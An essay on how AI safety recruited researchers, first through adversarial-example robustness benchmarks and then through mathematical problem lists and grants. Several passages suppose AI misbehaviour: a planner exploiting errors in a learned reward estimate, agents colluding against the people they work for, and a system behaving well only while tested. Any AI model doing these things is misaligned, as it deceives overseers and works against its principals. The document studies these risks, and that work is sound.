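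The score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack. It is less trustworthy than an ordinary benchmark score because the true worst case is usually too hard to compute. Researchers have to approximate it, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Each new defence therefore gave other researchers a chance to write a paper breaking it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that by July 2018, three such papers had shown that 18 defences in total were weaker than their inventors had reported.

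Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences and broke them all. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) credits the inventors of ten of the thirteen with at least trying to design an attack against their own defence. But the defences failed in the same way as earlier ones, by making a harmful change harder to find with the usual method without making the model any less vulnerable to it.

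Many of the published results on defences were wrong, which Carlini partly blames on incentives. Someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to attack it seriously, because a successful attack would leave nothing to publish. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defences at a time, and there were too few expert reviewers to check them. A researcher choosing her next four years of work would have found the subject attractive, since it offered a high chance of a publishable result each year.

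### Papers and scores up to 2026

The field grew quickly. Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 1,000 papers by August 2019, with more than one new paper appearing each day. He also kept a public list, which had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has since continued the list with a program trained on his choices. By 1 September 2026, it had added 2,806 papers, about eight a day.

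These figures overstate the growth of the original problem, because the program includes any paper it rates at least 40 percent likely to belong and because the subject has widened. The August 2026 titles include some on traffic signs and malware detectors, but also many on attacks against language models, the documents they use and the robots they control. A count of papers also doesn't show how many people entered the field or how many stayed.

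RobustBench, a public leaderboard, provides a more consistent record of progress on the standard problem. It tests defences with the same set of attacks and lowers a defence's score when someone finds a better attack. The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 among models published up to each date.

| Models published by the end of | Best robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | 44.0% |
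| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

An undefended network scores 0 percent, so this is real progress. But under attack the best model still mislabels more than a quarter of tiny images in only ten categories. Training it was also expensive and used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images.

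The 2024 model was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks it first in June. The amount of computing needed for testing may be one reason for the lack of progress. Attacking a single picture means running the network dozens of times, so to save computing, the paper evaluates its own method on only a quarter of the test pictures. People may also have lost interest in the problem or stopped submitting their models. The leaderboard doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

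Robust models are also less accurate when nobody is attacking them. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories. These averages are approximate because, for more than half of the models across all the tests, Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary model of exactly the same design and used a related one.

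Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attackers turn up, as Goodfellow points out. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5 percent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 93.7 percent for the most robust one. Suppose that attackers supply a share q of the pictures, and that the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. The two models are equally accurate overall when

(1 − q) × 99.5 = (1 − q) × 93.7 + q × 73.7,

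which gives q ≈ 0.07. The robust model is the better choice only if attackers supply more than about 7 percent of the pictures, and few owners of an image classifier expect that many.

### Rules that matched few attackers

Gilmer and colleagues asked who these attackers might be. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Most presented this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues sorted possible attackers by what they are free to do and looked for a real example of each.

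| What the attacker may do | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Change a given input so that nobody can tell | None that they found convincing |
| Change a given input but keep its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Supply anything that looks or sounds normal | Getting past cameras and guards in disguise |
| Supply anything that carries a certain content | Sending spam or malware |
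| Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a strange border. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can knock over the stop sign, which always works and is easier than calculating a subtle pattern of stickers for it. The usual formula for the size of a change to an image is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most pictures it counts as a large change.

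Goodfellow was one of the paper's five authors and had helped write the OpenAI article that invited people to work on adversarial examples the year before. In a lecture a month before the paper, he called the small-change game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", good for basic research because it was clear and difficult, but "not a current, applied security problem". He also explained that researchers had limited the size of the change because of labelling. An attacker's new picture has no label, and paying people to label every one is slow and expensive. If the picture is close enough to a labelled one, researchers can assume that it has the same label and score the results by computer. They adopted the limit because it made a benchmark possible, but many of them then treated it as a description of an attacker.

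McCarthy had complained that chess programmers were competing to win instead of using chess to study intelligence. The same could be said of researchers who spent years raising a score on CIFAR-10, but research on small changes to images is easier to justify than computer chess. An attacker with more freedom can still choose to make small changes, so a model that fails the standard test is also vulnerable to more realistic attackers. The long series of broken defences therefore provided real information about neural networks. A high score would have been much less informative, because a model can resist small changes and still fail when someone rotates the picture.

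### A contest that never left its warm-up

In September 2018, Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* a contest with looser rules, under which attackers could submit any picture. Five of the six organisers worked at Google Brain, and the sixth was OpenAI's Paul Christiano, who had helped write the 2016 list of concrete problems.

The task was to tell a bird from a bicycle. Defenders had to publish their models in full, and a model could decline to answer when it was unsure. To stop it from declining every time, the organisers required it to correctly label at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures. An attacker won by finding a picture that all the human judges agreed was a bird and that the model confidently called a bicycle, or the reverse. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days.

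This was much closer to the target question. Brown and colleagues wanted machine learning systems that "never make confident mistakes", which would protect people from accidents as well as from attackers. A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong could ask for help, as the cleaning robot might before throwing away a stray phone.

The contest began with a warm-up against a few fixed attacks, to check that the basic task was possible. On one of them, a standard network that Google had trained on ImageNet got only 1.6 percent right, counting only the 80 percent of pictures on which it was most confident. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a model that scored 100 percent on every attack. On their project page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organisers announced that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest.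 The announcement was still there in November 2025. According to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, nobody had changed the project's code since September 2020, so the full contest almost certainly never opened.

The project page gives no reason. The new rules may have removed what had made the old problem easy to enter. Before, a defender could publish after raising a score by two points, and a computer did the judging. Under the new rules, a single bad picture could defeat a defence, and people had to judge every attack. The organisers also had not decided the size of the prize. DARPA doubled its prize and set another date after every vehicle failed in its first desert race, but it had a budget and staff for the purpose.

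### Robustness on a longer list

Three years after Gilmer and colleagues published their critique, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that most researchers were still working on small changes to inputs. They advised researchers not to focus too heavily on "any one particular simplification", and suggested studying attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance.

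They also made robustness the first of four problems in a larger programme. The others were monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (building models that pursue human values, even though these are hard to specify) and external safety (using machine learning to reduce risks such as cyberattacks). Robustness now covered rare disasters as well as attackers. One of their examples was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

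The list was meant to draw academics into AI safety. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". This was probably true, but leaving that discussion out meant that newcomers could take up the work without learning the main reason for it. According to the post, adversarial robustness was well known in machine learning, whereas "just a handful of people" were working on how to stop models from seeking more power than they need.

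The post does claim a connection between robustness and the target question, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, spell out a version of it. Suppose a future AI system chooses its plans with the help of a neural network that estimates how much people would like each one. If R(a) is the true value of a plan a, and R̂(a) is the network's estimate, the system looks for

max R̂(a) over all plans a.

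This has the same form as the attacker's problem, with the AI system in the attacker's place. The search will tend to pick plans that the network overrates, even if nobody intends any harm, and a more powerful search will tend to find worse errors. For example, suppose all plans are equally good and the network's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 plans will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9.

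This link is better than the general analogy Goodfellow and his co-authors drew in 2017 because it doesn't require a human attacker. But the new formula has no ε, so a planner can choose any plan it can generate, not only those close to one that people have already approved. Resistance to small changes may be necessary here too, but most of the problem lies beyond the small changes that the standard benchmark tests. Research under the looser rules that Gilmer and colleagues proposed would have been more relevant.

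### Safety or general ability?

A safety benchmark can also mislead if models improve on it simply by becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such improvements as progress on safety. They mention grant applications as one cause, because applicants have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research.

To find out which benchmarks were open to this, they gave 26 chatbots twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread, then used a standard statistical method to find the weighted sum that captured the most variation between the models, about 71 percent. This sum was the capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order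 is identical and −1 if it is reversed. With four models, swapping first place with second and third with fourth gives a correlation of 0.6.

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81. By comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. For robustness, the results depended on the kind of test. (For image models, Ren and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability.)

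| Test of robustness | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A, a fixed set of confusing photographs | 0.98 |
| ANLI, a fixed set of questions written to fool earlier language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered sentences | 0.66 |
| Small calculated changes to ImageNet pictures | −0.42 |
| Three kinds of attempt to make chatbots break their rules | −0.28 to −0.43 |

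Better models improved on the fixed test sets without anyone working on robustness, so a researcher who had spent years on ImageNet-A could have waited for general progress instead. The same models did not get better at resisting attackers. This evidence suggests that the standard small-change problem was a real safety problem that general progress was not solving, which supports the people who chose it in 2017. But Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good. The benchmark may still have little to do with any danger, which was Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about small changes. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since worked much harder on making chatbots resist attack.

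The similarity between the last two rows suggests that some of the early work carried over. Ren and colleagues describe one of the attacks on chatbots as a direct counterpart of the usual attack on pictures, since both work by calculating which small changes to the input will do the most damage. Researchers also kept the habit of testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. But someone trying to misuse a chatbot may write anything, so researchers had to give up the small bound on changes to the input. Work on language models thus moved the field towards more realistic rules, after argument and a prize contest had failed to do so.

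### Where the researchers went

Safety funders were supporting robustness researchers more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million for Aleksander Madry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and used the same phrase for a grant to Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Together with six other grants, to Dimitris Tsipras, Ludwig Schmidt, Cihang Xie, Aditi Raghunathan, Shibani Santurkar and Robin Jia, these total about $4.1 million. At least three of the eight researchers were receiving support by August 2021.

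The grants show what the funder hoped for, but not what the researchers thought. Madry's group had already built the 2018 defence in the first row of the RobustBench table above, so he needed no persuading to work on the entry problem. If he would have done the same research with other money, the grant changed little except how that research was described.

Some of the best-known researchers on adversarial examples later worked on the safety of advanced AI, but several of them had started in AI safety.

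| Researcher | Work on robustness | Work on the safety of advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | Helped to design the 2018 contest | Co-wrote the 2016 list of concrete problems |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Co-wrote the 2021 list | Co-wrote the 2016 list |
| Tom Brown | Led the paper on the 2018 contest | Co-wrote a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
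| Aleksander Madry | Built the 2018 defence | Led OpenAI's team on severe risks from 2023 to 2024 |
| Zico Kolter | Developed defences with mathematical guarantees | Joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee |
| Nicholas Carlini | Broke dozens of defences | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |

Christiano, Steinhardt and Brown were already interested in advanced AI when they took up these robustness projects, so they were closer to being recruiters than recruits. Madry, Kolter and Carlini are more likely to have come to AI safety through robustness work. All three made the moves in the table after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

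That timing favours the explanation that language models drew them in. By 2023 a machine learning researcher could watch a capable system misbehave on a laptop, and companies were paying well for people who could find its faults. Many researchers who had never worked on robustness also moved to language models. Carlini is a partial exception, because he had already co-authored *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. But he seems to have kept working on the entry problem rather than moving on to another, and he has described his motives mainly in terms of robustness. In 2020 he wrote that he believed in the research direction and thought robust machine learning was important, and when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, he said he would continue his research on adversarial machine learning there.

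The two explanations are compatible. Robustness researchers may have moved because of language models, and they already had skills the new work needed from years of breaking defences. In the invented example of the researcher's choice, the chatbots made a result on the target question more valuable, and the entry problem had already shortened the retraining. If so, the entry problem prepared researchers to move but could not have caused the move by itself.

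All of this evidence about people is anecdotal, and it comes from the most prominent researchers, who had the most job offers. It can't show what happened to the thousands of others who wrote the papers on Carlini's list. A fair test would follow everyone who submitted a defence to the main conferences between 2018 and 2020, and a similar group who had worked on an unrelated problem in computer vision. If the same share of both groups now works on the safety of advanced AI, then language models drew them to it, rather than adversarial examples.

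## Recruiting mathematicians and physicists into AI safety

Adversarial examples mostly attracted people who already worked in machine learning. Recruiters who think AI safety lacks the right theory have instead sought mathematicians and physicists. These recruiters had no dataset or leaderboard to offer newcomers, so they offered theorems to prove.

### Alignment as mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried this first. In the early 2010s, its researchers often said that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and they tried to divide it into problems that mathematicians would enjoy. One was how a reasoner with limited time should bet on statements it has not yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains MIRI's answer, logical induction, which gives each statement φ a price ℙₙ(φ) on day n, as if it were a share.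 The prices are acceptable if no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profit from them.

In November 2016, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on logical induction, posted *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* online. He had been meeting many people in mathematics, logic and theoretical computer science who wanted to know what they could contribute. He gave them two problems, one on defining "logical control" and one on bounded rationality, and deliberately left out why either mattered for controlling AI. A logician could therefore start work without hearing the case for worrying about AI, as academics later could with the list by Hendrycks and colleagues.

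Some of those involved now think the effort fell far short. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. One former MIRI researcher has since concluded that alignment is mainly a conceptual problem about what minds are, and doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter. The problems also had not reached everyone they might have suited. In 2022 a forum user who had so far found nothing appealing enough asked what the coolest topics in AI safety were "to a hopelessly pure mathematician".

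The theorems have lasted better than the programme. Logicians still work on several of them, and the first problem on a much longer list comes from one of them.

### Levine's invitation

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, published his invitation in September 2026 and said openly that it was meant to recruit. He arranged it by mathematical field so that readers could turn to their own, and posed eight problems that he thinks a working mathematician can start on without experience in AI safety. Unlike Critch in 2016, Levine explains the danger that motivates each problem.

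| Field | What he asks | The worry behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | How long a proof do two programs need before they can cooperate? | AI agents may make deals with each other, or collude against people |
| Probability | How many experiments reveal what an agent believes about the world? | An agent with good goals and false beliefs can still do harm |
| Algebra | When does a standard method recover the concepts a network has stored? | Nobody can read most of a network's reasoning |
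| Analysis | Which of two rules does a network learn when both fit its training data? | A system may behave well only while people are testing it |

AI systems did much of the preparation. Levine had one model summarise about 100 safety papers and draft the sections, which he then edited extensively. In July 2026 a second model, Claude Fable 5, wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight. He asked a third, GPT 5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was open, clearly posed and plausibly relevant. The problems that passed became the first entries in a public collection.

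### A problem about two programs

The logic problem concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate, so it's not obvious that either will.

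They do, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb showed that if the axioms prove □P → P, then they also prove P itself. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. The axioms are strong enough to establish this about the two programs, so they prove □P → P.
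3. By Löb's theorem, they prove P.
4. A proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as the axioms prove only true statements about what programs do.

This version of FairBot may search for ever, which no real program can afford to do. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k symbols and argued that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine asks how large that is. In general terms, a mathematician would have to find the smallest function F such that

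a proof of (□P → P) with k symbols guarantees a proof of P with at most F(k, |P|) symbols,

where |P| is the length of the statement P. The difficulty is that Löb's argument requires the axioms to prove facts about their own proofs. Writing out a proof about a proof takes extra symbols, and the number depends on the logical system and on how it encodes proofs as numbers.

The growth rate of F determines whether the theorem has any practical use. Suppose k is 1,000, and ignore the length of P. If F grows like k², a million symbols are enough, and a computer can check such a proof almost instantly. If F grows like 2ᵏ, the proof might need about 10³⁰¹ symbols, and no computer could store it. Even with quadratic growth, the agents could not find the proof by blind search, because a program that tries every string of a million symbols would never finish in practice. They would need a clever search,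 or one of them would have to give the other the proof.

Levine suggests starting by writing a small proof-searching program for two particular agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. The theory also needs repair, since GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof when checking this problem. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have since proved a version in Lean.

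This is a good entry problem, since a logician would value an answer even without any interest in AI. Its link to the target question is weaker. Levine argues that AI agents will increasingly deal with one another and may be able to show each other their code, which people can't do with their intentions. An explicit bound would help designers work out when such agents could trust each other, and when they could collude against the people they work for. But FairBot's code is a few lines long, whereas today's agents are neural networks with billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove much about what they will do. Levine mentions a rival approach, in which a program runs its opponent's code to see what it does. This looks easier to apply to neural networks, because running a network doesn't require understanding it.

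The analysis problem in the table is more closely related to the danger. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right, because it had learned "move right" instead of "reach the coin". Levine asks for the probability that a small network learns the wrong rule if the coin is somewhere else in a fraction ε of the training games. Mathematicians can prove the answer for the simplest programs, but the question is already open for a network with just two artificial neurons in its middle layer.

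### Public money for theorists

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, had proposed in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe to use. For example, an AI system might design a controller for an electricity grid. People would supply a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, and the AI system would have to return the controller with a proof that it never happens in the model. Engineers would then need to check only the proof, although it offers no protection where the model is wrong.

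Nobody had a language for writing such models, requirements and proofs together, and ARIA made that the entry problem. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The teams were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Many of them already did similar work, which by Myers's estimates should have made them much cheaper to recruit, but also made it easy to relabel existing research as AI safety. A project called "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", for example, may have brought a mathematician into the field, or may have continued earlier research under a new heading.

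ARIA then changed the programme's direction faster than its recruits could have changed theirs. In November 2025 it stopped a competition that would have given a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the programme's machine learning side. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would therefore probably emerge without ARIA's money. Nora Ammann later succeeded him as director. By May 2026 the programme had turned to tools for checking software and to cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects, including one on containing AI agents.

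In August 2026 ARIA absorbed the research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. It left existing grants alone, and according to a note on Dalrymple's paper, the original aims continue in the new area. However, a category theorist who wanted to join in December 2026 would have found the theory call closed. ARIA's open call was for teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with computer-checked proofs that the software has the properties they promise. Dalrymple's argument for the change is reasonable, since better software would protect people from attackers who use AI. But this work differs from the theory ARIA first asked for, and much of it suits engineers better than mathematicians.

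The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited more broadly. In *The Alignment Project*, its call for the project of that name, AISI welcomed beginners and said that success would need researchers from many fields who "may have never considered this topic before". Applicants had to address one of two questions from AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Each question sets a goal, and applicants had to work out how to pursue it with the skills they had.

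AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. The total budget grew to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. When the first grants were announced in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

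The response shows that many academics will propose work on alignment when someone offers to pay for it, but not how much they care about the subject. A useful test would be to check how many of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants pursued their ideas without the grant. If many did, the subject itself attracted them.

The US National Science Foundation invited proposals in 2023 and 2024 for its programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The grant holders met other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, and the organiser, Rajeev Alur, gathered their discussions in *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Most of the grant holders came from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware) or research on computer-controlled machines. Engineers in these fields were already proving that machines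 stay within safe limits, for example that a drone never hits the ceiling. The participants' definitions of safety for AI in general ranged from limits of this kind to "bad things do not happen". Specific limits give mathematicians something to prove, although the broader definition is closer to what worries people about advanced AI.

Physicists got a smaller invitation in July 2025, when Apart Research, which runs short research events, held a weekend contest for them with two other groups, PIBBSS and Timaeus, offering $2,000 in prizes. The organisers argued that experiments on the insides of neural networks had advanced faster than theory, and that physicists are good at building simple models of messy systems. They suggested five areas, including why networks sometimes improve suddenly as they train, which resembles a liquid turning solid. Beginners could submit a research proposal or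 a review of existing work instead of a result. A weekend can introduce physicists to the subject, but Delbrück gave his recruits a summer course and a laboratory to return to.

Mathematicians have begun to organise longer meetings. In late 2025 the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran the six-week *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but didn't know where to begin. In autumn 2026 the Fields Institute in Toronto was holding a lecture course, *Mathematics for AI Safety*.

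### The keys and the streetlight

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks tractable problems have damaged the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on a hard problem, how to extract an AI system's knowledge when its sensors might have been tampered with. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Bob works on an easier problem, has small results to show, and keeps his funding.

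A field can shift toward easier problems without anyone judging badly. Suppose 100 people arrive, and half work on an easy problem and half on a hard one. After a year, 60 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second have a result, and only people with results stay. About 30 people remain on the easy problem and two or three on the hard one, so the share working on the easy problem has risen from half to more than 90 percent.

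Wentworth adds that many people turn away from hard problems within seconds because they can't see how to begin, then invent a justification. He blames the field's reliance on student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and proposes looking elsewhere for recruits. He thinks the hard problems need roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and would like such recruits to form a community largely separate from the present field.

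His evidence about physicists is weak. He had met many who could see a way into the hard problems, particularly at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, but physicists who can't see a way in are unlikely to attend it. One reader wrote in a later review that he was also wrong about the training of some current recruits, and that much of what he calls looking under the streetlight is a sensible choice of solvable problems. Another reader agreed with much of his diagnosis but thought researchers can do excellent work by following their curiosity, because the field needs a deep scientific understanding of AI as well as a solution to one big problem.

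The history of phage research at least partly supports the second reviewer. Luria and Delbrück learned what to ask next from experiments that worked, rather than starting with the structure of the gene. Work on *Phycomyces* supports Wentworth, since researchers published measurements for decades without getting much closer to the mechanism.

A separate community would also have drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how far AI safety has already withdrawn from universities and how much distrust this has caused. Naomi Saphra, who studies the workings of language models, compares academics' earlier suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers who study language complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering their methods. Physicists who talked mainly to each other could easily repeat that mistake.

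Wei Dai, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, objects to tractable problems for a different reason. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and politicians can easily see that it is serious and unsolved. They are then unlikely to release a dangerous system until someone solves it. They would overlook an illegible problem, so they might release the system anyway. If Dai is right, solving only the legible problems could do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

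This is an awkward argument for recruiters, because outsiders will take up a problem only if they can see that it matters. But the argument assumes that companies wait for solutions, and they often haven't. Companies knew that people could talk chatbots into breaking their rules, and released the chatbots anyway. Dai also values work that makes an illegible problem legible, and mathematicians may be able to help by defining the problem precisely.

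Some AI safety problems may not yet be precise enough to give to mathematicians and physicists. For example, an AI system might have to consider what would happen if its own program gave a different output. The program's output is a mathematical fact, so this means assuming a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a false statement. Researchers would have to agree on what a sensible answer should look like, which is partly a philosophical question, before newcomers had anything to prove.

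Even experts can find it hard to write a good list of open problems. Organisers of an alignment conference asked for open problems in Kumar (2025), *contributing to an open problems list*. Quinn Dougherty replied that he often struggled to produce a list for his own area, which uses proofs to guarantee safety. Much of his work was basic engineering, which is dull to read about in such a list.

### Mathematicians on the move

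In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. He had already co-written a paper on how AI might kill most or all of humanity. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026), he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and an AI company the best place to work on it. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reports that Tsimerman is on leave from Toronto and that AI companies are "raiding universities".

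He seems to have moved because he was worried about the target question and could see his old field changing, not because of a list of problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), quotes him as saying that he doesn't expect mathematics to survive as a profession in its present form. He had also written that if someone proved a general form of one conjecture, his main research area would disappear and everyone in it would have to look for new problems. Three days before QbitAI's report, one of his students, who works at Anthropic, had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

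The invented researcher who is choosing her next four years shows how much this could matter. Her old problem was worth 20.8 to her and the target question only 2.4. Suppose AI systems now reach most results first, and her yearly chance of a result on the old problem falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The old problem is then worth

4 × [0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2] = 1.6,

so she would do better to go straight to the target question, even with two years of retraining. An entry problem whose chances fell by the same amount would be worth 2.8, which is hardly better. Recruiters used to have to compensate mathematicians for leaving good problems, and may soon have to do so much less.

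A mathematician who leaves a university for an AI company has not necessarily joined AI safety, and most jobs at these companies involve making systems more capable. For that reason, some mathematicians who worry about AI would rather persuade colleagues not to join the companies at all than give those colleagues safety problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Xiaoyu He, a mathematician who worries about AI, as saying that mathematicians cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles", which he calls "our unique way of dissociating". If he is right, a list of elegant safety problems could help mathematicians avoid thinking about the danger it was meant to introduce.

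AI systems may also solve the problems before recruits can. Researchers already have an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs like FairBot, and a site that collects computer-checked proofs about AI safety now publishes verdicts on solutions to problems from Levine's collection. This helps people who only want the theorems, but recruiters who hoped newcomers would learn the subject by proving theorems will have to find other work for them.

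One candidate is choosing definitions. Another of Levine's problems is to show that, when a network learns in stages, a measure of its complexity rises at each stage. The usual measure makes no sense at the points where the network pauses, so the mathematician first has to invent one that does. An AI system can propose definitions and prove theorems about them, but someone still has to judge whether any of the definitions captures what makes a network safe.
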